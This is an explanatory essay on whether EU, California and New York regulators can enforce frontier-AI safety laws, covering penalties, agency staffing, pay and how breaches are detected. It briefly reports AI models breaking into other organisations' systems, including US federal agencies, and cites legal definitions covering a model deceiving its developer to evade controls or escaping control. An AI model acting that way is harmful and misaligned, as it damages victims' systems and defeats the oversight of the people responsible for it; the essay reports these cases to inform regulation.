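# Can regulators enforce AI obligations against the world's best-funded companies?

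## What must be enforced, and who has to enforce it?

Three laws now regulate the companies that build the most powerful AI models: the European Union's AI Act, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act). They apply to a small group of developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the duties they impose mostly concern safety and transparency. A developer must assess whether its models could cause severe harm, write down what it does about that risk, publish or hand over what it has written, and report serious incidents. The leading developers already did much of this voluntarily but inconsistently, and California's legislature cited that inconsistency as a reason to make it compulsory.

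Enforcing such a duty takes five steps in a fixed order. An authority has to learn that a company may have broken a rule, prove the breach, impose a sanction and collect it. The company then has to change its conduct, which is the purpose of enforcement.

Suppose a developer promises in its published safety plan to test every new model for its ability to help build biological weapons, then releases one without the test. The authority will not find out unless an employee talks or a document reveals the breach. If it does find out, it has to show that the plan required this test for this model, while the developer's lawyers argue for a different reading. It then has to impose a fine and collect it, perhaps after years of appeals, and even then the developer may still be skipping tests. Enforcement can fail at any of these five steps, and strength at one does not make up for weakness at another.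 A maximum fine in the billions, for example, is no use against a breach that nobody discovers. If each step succeeded four times in five (an invented figure, and probably a generous one), only about a third of breaches would lead to changed conduct.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act has taken effect in phases since August 2024 and covers many uses of AI. The chapter that matters for the big developers is the one on general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and which other companies can build into many products. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, explains in its questions and answers on the Act that these rules bind any provider that places such a model on the EU market, wherever it is headquartered.

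Every provider has to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on its model, maintain a copyright policy and summarise its training data. Providers of models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk (roughly the most advanced ones) must also evaluate them, assess and mitigate the risks, track and report serious incidents, and maintain cybersecurity. According to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the duties have applied to newly released models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

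The Commission acts here through its AI Office, so the whole EU has one enforcer. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) contrasts this with the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, where dividing the work among 27 national authorities has slowed enforcement.

The AI Office's most basic tool is the request for information, a formal demand for documents or answers. The European Commission's published text of *Article 91* lets the Commission demand the documentation a provider must already keep, plus anything else it needs to judge compliance. The request must give its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and point to the fines for false answers. A provider may let its lawyers reply, but it remains fully responsible if the reply is incomplete or misleading.

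Documents only show what a company has written about its model. Article 92 therefore allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself if the documents are insufficient or if the Act's scientific panel of independent experts has issued an alert about systemic risk. According to Christoph, the AI Office can appoint outside experts to do this and can request access through an API (the interface other software uses to call a model) or other technical means, including the source code.

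Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can also request that a provider take steps to comply, mitigate a risk or, at the extreme, restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that does not comply with a request can be fined. The Commission may request mitigation only where an Article 92 evaluation has already raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level. An AI Office without the staff to run evaluations would therefore also lose the power to request mitigation, although it could still pursue a fine.

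Article 93 also allows for settlement. Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers commitments to mitigate the risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and declare the matter closed. EU competition law has a similar procedure, which can change a company's conduct without years of litigation, but nobody formally establishes whether the company broke the law.

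Behind all of this stand the fines. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the ceiling at 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two figures meet at a turnover of €500 million, so for the richest developers only the percentage counts. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts it at more than €9 billion. The Commission can fine a provider that, intentionally or through negligence, does any of the following:

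- infringes the Act's rules for general-purpose models
- fails to answer a request for information, or answers it falsely or incompletely
- fails to comply with a requested measure
- refuses access to a model for an evaluation

The 3% ceiling in Article 101 covers all four grounds. Christoph gives a lower ceiling for withholding information or access, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, but the article contains no such tier.

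The Commission imposes these fines itself, without first going to a judge. It must send the provider its preliminary findings, hear the provider's reply, and weigh the nature, gravity and duration of the breach. The provider can then appeal to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine, so an appeal carries some risk for the company.

A voluntary Code of Practice describes how providers can meet their duties. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, and Meta is the most prominent developer that has not. Signatories can expect more trust and fewer information requests from the Commission, which must also consider their commitments under the Code when it sets a fine.

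It is unclear how soon the AI Office will use its formal powers. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a page the European Commission published for the August 2026 changeover, the Office describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as its "first tool of choice". It plans to continue them, perhaps more intensively, and to use its powers where dialogue is not enough. This is a reasonable approach for a new supervisor, but it makes the early period hard to judge from outside. Until the Commission publishes a result, a dialogue that improves a company's safety practice can look the same as one that achieves nothing.

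### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, the year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the strategy as transparency first, to build the evidence for later regulation.

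The law applies to "frontier developers", those who train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its obligations fall on large frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including affiliates' revenue, exceeds $500 million. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legal archive AGORA's copy of the statute, defines the "catastrophic risk" the law addresses as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

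A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The statute lists the topics the framework must cover, such as how the developer decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it uses outside assessors and how it secures unreleased models. The statute doesn't set the thresholds or safeguards, so each company in effect writes the rules that the state will enforce against it, and a company can make a breach less likely by promising less. The state can also enforce a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, though statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt.

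Developers must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, and large developers must include a summary of their risk assessments. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, by default every three months. Frontier developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" to that office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

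California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Theft of a model's weights, its learned numerical parameters, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights and nobody had yet been hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft to California as a critical safety incident.

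*Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, as reproduced by Public.Law, sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for a large frontier developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a forbidden statement, fails to report an incident or departs from its own framework. Only the state's attorney general can sue to recover the penalty. The Office of Emergency Services reads the reports but cannot fine anyone. The section sets no penalty for smaller frontier developers, although some of the law's duties apply to them too. The law also doesn't explain how to count violations, which could matter more than the $1 million figure. A court will probably have to decide whether a month of unreported incidents is one violation or thirty.

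### New York's RAISE Act

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of unsafe models, but the final law only requires developers to address such risks in their safety plans, as Edwards (2026) reports in *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI*. In December 2025, after agreeing changes with lawmakers, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act, and the final text followed on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

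The final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies much of California's law, including the definitions of frontier developers, catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents. Some of the small differences help an enforcer. New York requires a developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while California requires only that it "describes" how the developer "approaches" the topic. New York's wording should leave less room for vagueness. Incident reports are due within 72 hours instead of 15 days. That period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to support a reasonable belief that one has, so a company cannot extend the deadline by putting off its own conclusion.

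New York has also created a dedicated supervisor, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), within the state's Department of Financial Services. DIGIT will receive the incident reports and keep a register of large frontier developers, whose fees will fund it. It can write further rules, including extra reporting requirements. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* notes that California gave its own agency no such broad power, and that the New York department has regulated cybersecurity for almost a decade. DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, as EconoTimes reported in *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

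DIGIT has little power of its own to punish developers. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current registration, but the office can charge an unregistered one only $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees. For larger penalties, the attorney general has to sue, and can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The statute sets these amounts as maximums, although Davis Wright Tremaine describes the fines as "starting at $1 million". On 17 November 2026, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit that will enforce the state's AI laws, investigate potential harms and help develop policy, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026).

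Both states may add to these duties. In September 2026, Newsom ordered a panel of experts to consider independent audits and a compulsory shutoff mechanism, though the order required neither, as CBS News reported in *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). Hochul has also raised the idea of a shutoff.

### Where the three laws differ

| Law | Enforcer | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Start date |
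|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | European Commission, through the AI Office | Documentation, copyright policy and training-data summary; for systemic-risk models also evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties: 2 August 2025. Enforcement powers: 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Attorney general | Published safety framework and compliance with it; transparency reports; incident reports within 15 days | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
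| New York RAISE Act | Attorney general; DIGIT for registration | As in California, with incident reports within 72 hours, plus registration | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for failure to register | 1 January 2027 |

The regulators' investigative powers differ as much as their penalty ceilings. Under Articles 91 and 92, the AI Office can demand documents and test a model. Neither state law includes equivalent powers, so an attorney general who suspects a breach has to rely on the reports that developers file, on whistleblowers (whom SB 53 protects from retaliation) and on investigative powers from other state law.

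The Commission and the states also impose penalties differently. The Commission can fine a provider first and defend its decision in court afterwards, while a state attorney general has to win or settle a lawsuit before a developer owes anything under either state's penalty section. The Commission can also ask for a model's withdrawal and fine a provider that fails to comply. Neither state's penalty section mentions an injunction (a court order to do something or stop doing it), so an attorney general who wants one has to find the authority for it elsewhere in the law.

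### Consumer-protection law

Outside AI-specific statutes, the most likely basis for enforcement is general consumer-protection law, which applies to AI companies as it does to any other business. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, and state attorneys general enforce similar state laws. The duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act are expressly cumulative with those under other law, so these older rules still apply. A developer that lied to the public about its safety testing could therefore face one claim under the AI statute and another for deceiving consumers.

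Consumer law also applies to cases that the AI statutes leave out. It has no computing threshold and does not require 50 casualties, so an attorney general can use it against a small chatbot company or over harm to a single child. It is less suited to enforcing the frontier duties. A developer that quietly skips a safety test has not obviously deceived a consumer, unless it had told the public it would run one.

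## How large is the gap in money and staff?

The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, just before it gained its enforcement powers, but only about half of them enforce the AI Act. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cites a Commission official's figures of 34 people in the regulation and compliance unit and 38 in the AI safety unit. The other four units work on robotics, innovation policy, health and "societal good", according to the European Commission's *European AI Office* page.

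Other counts differ by a few people. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, told the European Parliament earlier in 2026 that the safety unit had over 40 staff, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The Office has grown. In December 2024 it had about 85 staff, about 30 of whom were working on the Act, according to *Getting serious about AI rules* (2024) by Voss, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the law.

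The Office has also grown more slowly than it planned. In September 2025 it had more than 125 staff and intended to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. That would have brought the total to about 160, but seven months after the deadline the Office was still about 15 people short.

At the end of July 2026, the European Commission had proposed new posts for monitoring AI companies, but they still depended on the EU's 2027 budget, as Soares explains. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reported these proposed posts as 38 people the EU was adding. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* puts the number at about 40 contract posts, which the Commission expects to open during 2027.

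The Commission had asked for the same 38 posts eight months earlier for a different reason, although the timing of the new posts made them look like a response to that summer's AI security incidents. In those incidents, models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems.

### More staff, but also more work

The request appears in the financial statement attached to the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a package of amendments to the AI Act. The Omnibus extends the AI Office's supervision from models to many of the products built on them. According to Christoph, the Office becomes the only supervisor of AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and of AI systems that are part of very large online platforms. That should put ChatGPT under the Office's supervision, along with the OpenAI models it runs on. The Office can also supervise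 an AI feature in a social network, even if the network bought the model from another company.

The European Commission had started on this wider job by August 2026. Its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists both groups of products among those for which the AI Office now enforces the Act's transparency rules and its bans on harmful practices.

Supervising products is a lot of work. The European Commission's 2025 proposal listed obtaining the training data and source code of high-risk systems, overseeing real-world tests, dealing with incidents and complaints, and imposing penalties. Under the proposal, the Office would also check certain high-risk systems before they go on sale and, from 2028, run a "sandbox" in which companies can test products under supervision.

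The Commission estimated that all this would take 53 full-time posts, of which 38 would be new and 15 would be filled by moving the Office's existing staff. It put the cost at about €7.7 million in 2027. It wrote that current staffing was "only sufficient for the current scope of supervision".

If that estimate is right, the 38 recruits will leave the supervision of frontier models about as strong as it was. If the estimate is too low, model supervision will probably lose people to product supervision. The 15 transfers are already a concern because some are to be staff with legal and procedural expertise, whom the Office would also need for its first case against a model developer. The recruits are also late, since the Commission had budgeted for the extra staff for half of 2026 and the new work began in August without them.

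### How many people would be enough?

Voss wanted more than 200 people in the two enforcement units by the end of 2025, nearly three times as many as they have now. His benchmark was the team that enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to which Virkkunen had promised 200 staff.

According to Christoph, the think tank Pour Demain recommends having at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Christoph does not explain how Pour Demain reached that number, so the figure is better evidence that informed observers see a shortage than of how large it is.

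Another way to measure the gap is by the labour that testing requires, which *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) estimates. Running a model through standard benchmarks takes one to three people one week. Testing whether it can copy itself to other computers, deceive its users or help someone build a weapon of mass destruction takes 10 to 100 people one month.

To run the demanding tests on 12 new models a year, the AI Office would need between 10 and 100 people working on nothing else. The 38 people in its safety unit could run the smallest version of this programme but not the most thorough one, and they also have safety documents and incident reports to read. The Office doesn't have to test every model, though. The Act lets it start with documents and appoint outside experts, and it can draw on a scientific panel of 60, so a unit of 38 is not unreasonable. The estimate dates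 from 2024, and its tenfold range suggests that nobody knows what adequate supervision costs.

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) compares the AI Office with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates frontier models. METR has 30 staff and concentrates almost entirely on the risks from AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. The paper treats this as evidence of a "stark resource disparity", since the AI Office has to cover much more. That's fair, but the comparison can also be read more hopefully, because 30 skilled people are evidently enough to run serious evaluations of frontier models, although METR, unlike the AI Office, doesn't have to defend fines in court.

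Britain's AI Security Institute is much larger than either. Transformer reports that it had about 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, and that it began with £100 million, compared with €46.5 million for the AI Office. The institute studies and tests models but has no AI law to enforce, so its powers are weaker than the AI Office's.

### Agencies with many other jobs

The American agencies are bigger, but AI is a small part of what they do. Congress gave the Federal Trade Commission about $426 million for fiscal 2024, which paid for roughly 1,300 staff to enforce consumer protection and competition law across most of the US economy. The Justice Department's Antitrust Division, which shares the competition work, received $233 million. State attorneys general have similarly wide responsibilities.

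The kind of staff matters as well as the number. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* reproduces a table by the legal scholar Rory Van Loo comparing the number of lawyers at US agencies with the number of "monitors", staff who routinely check on companies. Monitors make up 95% of the combined total at the Federal Reserve, which supervises banks, and 93% at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but 3% at the FTC. The FTC mainly employs lawyers who bring cases once they have reason to think something has gone wrong, and it has hardly anyone whose job would be to notice a skipped safety test.

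The AI Office is in between. If its safety unit counts as monitors and its compliance unit as lawyers (a crude assumption), monitors make up 53% of the total, the same share as at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator.

In Britain, at least 13 regulators have some responsibility for AI, and none has AI as its only job. Three of them gave evidence to a parliamentary committee in February 2026: the Equality and Human Rights Commission, the Information Commissioner's Office, which oversees data protection, and the communications regulator Ofcom. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that they think existing law can largely deal with discrimination and other rights harms from AI, but that they lack capacity. Much of their enforcement is therefore reactive.

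The equality regulator has a strong case for more money, though agencies usually tell legislators they need more. Its budget has stood at £17.1 million since 2012, when that was already the minimum it needed for its statutory duties. Its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, called the freeze equivalent to a 35% cut.

National authorities in the EU, which enforce the AI Act for products outside the AI Office's remit, may be even worse off. "Most member states are almost broke," the parliamentary adviser Kai Zenner said in May 2025, as Riley (2025) reported in *EU AI Act Enforcement Hampered By Lack of Funding, Expertise*. Zenner expected authorities to need at least two to three years to build the capacity to regulate. He also doubted that governments would want to take action against AI companies, because many governments are investing heavily in them.

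### What a company would actually spend

Alphabet's revenue was just over $400 billion in 2025, so it took in the equivalent of the AI Office's €46.5 million in little more than an hour. Its capital spending, mostly on data centres and the equipment in them, was about $91 billion. Amazon's revenue that year was about $717 billion, Meta's was about $201 billion, and Microsoft's was $282 billion in the year to June 2025.

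Comparisons like this are a poor guide to who would win a case, because Alphabet spends nearly all of its money on things other than fighting the AI Office. The relevant figure is how much it would be willing to spend on one dispute. Companies rarely disclose this amount, which depends mostly on how much they stand to lose.

The maximum fine for Alphabet under the AI Act is more than €9 billion. If the company expected a fine of that size, spending another €100 million on legal and technical work would be worthwhile even if it reduced the fine by only 2%, or €180 million. That €100 million is about twice the AI Office's reported funding. A company can therefore have good reason to outspend its regulator on a single case, and raising the maximum fine makes that more likely. California's SB 53 limits penalties to $1 million per violation, so a company has far less reason to spend heavily unless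 it faces many violations at once or fears for its reputation.

Extra money also buys less and less. A case depends on a limited number of documents and legal questions, and a tenth law firm will find few arguments that the first nine missed. And the regulator can choose its target. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups that urged the Commission to use its new powers early, told Soares that the AI Office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models because it has so few people. If the Office put 20 of its 72 enforcement staff on one investigation, the company would face a reasonably strong team. But the Office would then have fewer people for everything else it is supposed to watch, and other companies could work that out.

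The AI Office can also draw on help that a count of its own staff leaves out. It is part of the Commission, which has decades of experience in competition cases against large companies, and the EU's cybersecurity agency gives the Commission technical support.

### Staff per company

The number of supervisors per company is a fairer measure than total wealth. If ten developers matter most (a guess, but a reasonable one for the most advanced models), the AI Office has about seven enforcement staff per company, of whom about four are in the safety unit. If all 27 companies that had signed the Code of Practice by September 2025 are counted, it has fewer than three per company. With 38 recruits, the figure for ten companies rises to 11, but those staff have to supervise products as well as models.

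The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had roughly 2,800 staff in 2024 and oversaw 94 operating power reactors, or about 30 people per reactor. The true figure is lower because some staff deal with waste, medical materials and other matters, but many operators own several reactors, so there are more staff per company than per reactor. Even if only half of the staff worked on reactors, each reactor would have about twice as many supervisors as each of the ten AI developers.

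The nuclear ratio is not a target, because supervising an AI developer is very different from supervising a reactor. Reactors of a given design change little for decades, so inspectors can learn them thoroughly. A leading AI company replaces its main model several times a year. Regulators probably need more supervisors per AI company, or at least supervisors who learn faster, and the AI Office has trouble hiring such people.

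### Pay and hiring

Job postings for the AI Office in 2025 offered $55,000 to $120,000 a year, and EU officials pay low taxes. Technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn seven figures, and Transformer reports that a few packages are worth hundreds of millions of dollars. An engineer who chooses the AI Office over a leading developer may therefore give up 90% of potential income.

Some people accept the lower pay, apparently because they value interesting work and feel a sense of public duty. The safety unit's early recruits included Jan Brauner from Oxford and the research organisation RAND, Simon Möller from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK institute. Transformer describes other obstacles besides pay. Hiring takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Recruits must be EU citizens, and there is informal pressure to balance the 27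 nationalities. The EU has few specialists of this kind, and many of them prefer London, Paris or the United States to Brussels.

The search for a lead scientific adviser shows how slow hiring can be. Applications closed in December 2024, and the post was still empty nine months later. By August 2026, Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor of computer science, had filled it.

The UK institute avoided several of these problems. It pays above normal civil service rates and hires people of nearly all nationalities for many technical jobs. It has recruited senior staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and at least two people left the AI Office to join it in 2025. A government body can evidently compete for these specialists without matching the companies' pay, if its pay and hiring rules are flexible enough.

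### Which shortage matters most?

The AI Office is shortest of engineers. Lawyers are easier to find, since the Commission employs many and a competition lawyer can learn the AI Act. But a lawyer cannot judge whether a company's evidence about a model's abilities is sound. Zenner argued that authorities need "some real experts" to understand what companies tell them. Without such experts, the Office would have to largely trust developers' accounts of their own models.

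Money is also a constraint, since 38 posts are waiting for a budget. But under the present rules, more money would mostly create more vacancies at the same salaries. Paying each of the 38 people in the safety unit an extra €400,000 a year would cost about €15 million, a trivial sum for the EU. The obstacles are rigid pay scales and the awkwardness of paying specialists several times as much as their bosses.

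The most serious shortage differs elsewhere. Britain's equality regulator, whose budget is frozen, mainly lacks money. California and New York probably need lawyers most, at least at first, because their attorneys general have to sue to obtain the larger penalties, and the simplest breaches, such as a missing safety framework or a late incident report, take little engineering to prove. The states would need the same kind of engineers as Brussels for harder cases, in which a company published its framework but did not follow it.

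## Can a small agency find out that a rule was broken?

An inspector who suspects a factory of polluting a river can test the water downstream, but a regulator has no such outside check for most of the duties on AI developers. If a company skips a safety test, the model it releases looks the same as it would have if the company had run the test, and the only evidence is in the company's records and its employees' memories. Economists call this an information asymmetry, meaning that one party knows something the other needs to know and cannot easily check.

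Banks also hold most of the evidence themselves, but they report it in standard formats, and their accounts have to agree with those of the institutions they deal with. AI developers have no comparable standards for safety evidence. Companies also use some of the models that matter most only internally, so no outsider can test them.

It can also be hard to say what counts as a breach when a developer has written its own safety framework. If the framework requires new tests whenever a model is "substantially more capable" than the last one, the company decides whether its new model qualifies. An agency that disagrees needs engineers, access to both models and a lot of computing power to prove its point.

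### What companies disclose

An agency can get information most easily from the company itself, but it receives an incident report only if the company notices the incident, decides that it meets the legal definition and sends the report. California alleges that OpenAI failed to disclose incidents.

Reporting probably works best for events that somebody else would notice anyway, such as the year's break-ins by AI agents. Their targets included several US federal agencies, according to *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026). A company takes a considerable risk by hiding a break-in, because the victim may go to the authorities. Hiding a skipped test is less risky, because nobody is harmed until something goes wrong.

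An agency can also ask companies for information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were less simple than that, and that providers of systemic-risk models had to answer additional questions. Mätzler's firm represents model providers, who had found the Office very cooperative until then.

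By November the Commission wanted more information from OpenAI and Anthropic. It asked how many safety incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, published by the advocacy group Future of Life Institute. It is a little worrying that the Commission was still asking for something as basic as the number of incidents months after the summer's break-ins. But it may already have known part of the answer, since investigators sometimes ask such questions to get the company's version on record.

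A more general weakness of requests is that an agency has to know what to ask for. A company can answer a badly framed question truthfully and reveal nothing, or send so many documents that a small team takes months to read them. The AI Act's fines for false answers deter lying only if the AI Office can recognise a lie. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify those claims, including how much computing power a company used and how its models scored in evaluations.

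The AI Office can check some claims by testing a model directly, and its lead scientific adviser now supports that work, according to the European Commission. But a test in November shows only what the model can do then, not whether the company ran the tests it had promised before releasing the model in March. If the Office found that a model could help build a biological weapon, and the company had denied this in its risk assessment, the Office would have strong evidence that the assessment was poor. If the Office found nothing, the company might still have skipped the promised tests, or the Office's engineers might have lacked the skill to draw out the model's abilities.

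### Whistleblowers and complaints

Employees are the people most likely to know that a company skipped a test. The AI Office opened a whistleblower tool at the end of November 2025, eight months before it could enforce the rules for general-purpose models. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among those who can use it. They can stay anonymous, and the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page describes a secure inbox through which the Office can ask them further questions without learning who they are. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) explains that legal protection against retaliation began only on 2 August 2026, so anyone who used the tool before then relied mainly on anonymity.

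California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers at frontier developers, but only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not retaliate against these employees for reporting a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority or their own managers. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports and send monthly updates to the employee who made the report. An engineer on another team who discovers that a test never took place would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

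Anonymity also offers less protection in a small team. If only six people knew that a test had not taken place, their employer could probably guess who reported it.

Some former employees of AI companies have been willing to speak publicly. Jacob Coxon, previously of Anthropic and OpenAI, and Alex Turner, previously of Google DeepMind, testified to New York City Council in October 2026. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Coxon called the industry's approach "extremely reckless" and that Turner warned about misaligned AI. Such warnings can influence legislators, but an enforcement lawyer needs much more specific evidence, such as the name of the model, the test the company promised and a message showing that nobody ran it.

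The AI Office has two other channels, both of which require complainants to identify themselves:

| Channel | Who can use it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to a provider | General-purpose models, and AI systems that the Office supervises |
| Complaint tool | Any person or organisation | AI systems that only the Office supervises |
| Downstream channel | Companies that build AI systems on another provider's model | Providers' duties for general-purpose models |

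The European Commission's public complaint tool is little help with frontier safety. The *AI Act complaints tool* page excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55 of the Act, which contain the main duties for general-purpose models. A member of the public can use the form to complain about ChatGPT as a product, but not to report that OpenAI failed to assess the risks of the underlying model.

Downstream companies can complain to the European Commission if they think a developer has breached those duties. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) page requires them to give reasons and enough information for the Commission to assess the alleged breach. They are well placed to notice missing technical documentation, since the developer must give it to them. But they are unlikely to know about a skipped safety test, and they may hesitate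 to accuse a supplier their product depends on. The Commission promises to treat complaints confidentially, which should reduce that hesitation a little.

### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

The best evidence on whether a small agency can detect breaches of an AI rule comes from New York City's Local Law 144. Since July 2023, the law has required employers that use certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote to have the tools independently audited for bias every year, post a summary of the audit on their website and notify candidates.

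The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If the tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.8. The law requires employers to publish the result but sets no minimum ratio, so a low ratio is not itself a violation.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers and candidate notices from 13. The study could not establish whether these low numbers meant widespread violations, because the law applies only if the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Employers judge for themselves whether their use qualifies, and two employers with identical software can come under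 different rules. A missing audit report might mean that the employer has no such tool, that it considers its tool exempt or that it is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance".

Employers also have a financial reason not to publish their audits. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. A discrimination case can cost much more, and a published audit could give the plaintiff evidence. Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8, the level below which a common rule of thumb suggests discrimination. Most of the tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results had good reason not to publish them.

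Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting 116 of the audits for *Auditing the Audits* (2025), partly because the city kept no public collection. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Some employers and auditors had replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, so the public could no longer see the earlier results.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. Its commissioner told the City Council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources to fill that gap and had not received many complaints (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

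The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, examined the department's first two years of enforcement and published the results in December 2025. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the auditors interviewed officials, read the department's procedures, made test calls to the city's 311 hotline and re-examined the department's review of 32 companies.

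Hoodline (2026) reports that the department had received two complaints about hiring tools in the period. Difficulty getting through to the department may be one reason there were so few. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the test calls never reached it. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer it was about.

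The department found one breach in its review of the 32 companies, but the auditors found at least 17 potential breaches in the same material. These concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the people who did them, the data and methods, and the way employers posted the results. The true number may be lower than 17, because the auditors' findings are not rulings and the department declined to investigate them all fully.

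All 32 companies had published their audits, so the department did not need a whistleblower or a legal demand to see them. According to DLA Piper, the department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help. The department would probably have caught many of the problems with better procedures and no new legal powers.

Even the auditors' figure leaves out the hardest cases, the employers that use a hiring tool and publish nothing. The 32 companies came from lists published by researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, and all of them had posted an audit. Outside researchers had done much of the city's searching, but they had no legal power to ask the other employers why they had posted nothing.

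Sources disagree about how far the city could have investigated on its own. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave the department no power to investigate proactively. The Comptroller's auditors later concluded that it could act proactively but rarely did. The auditors' view probably deserves more weight because they had examined the department's procedures from the inside.

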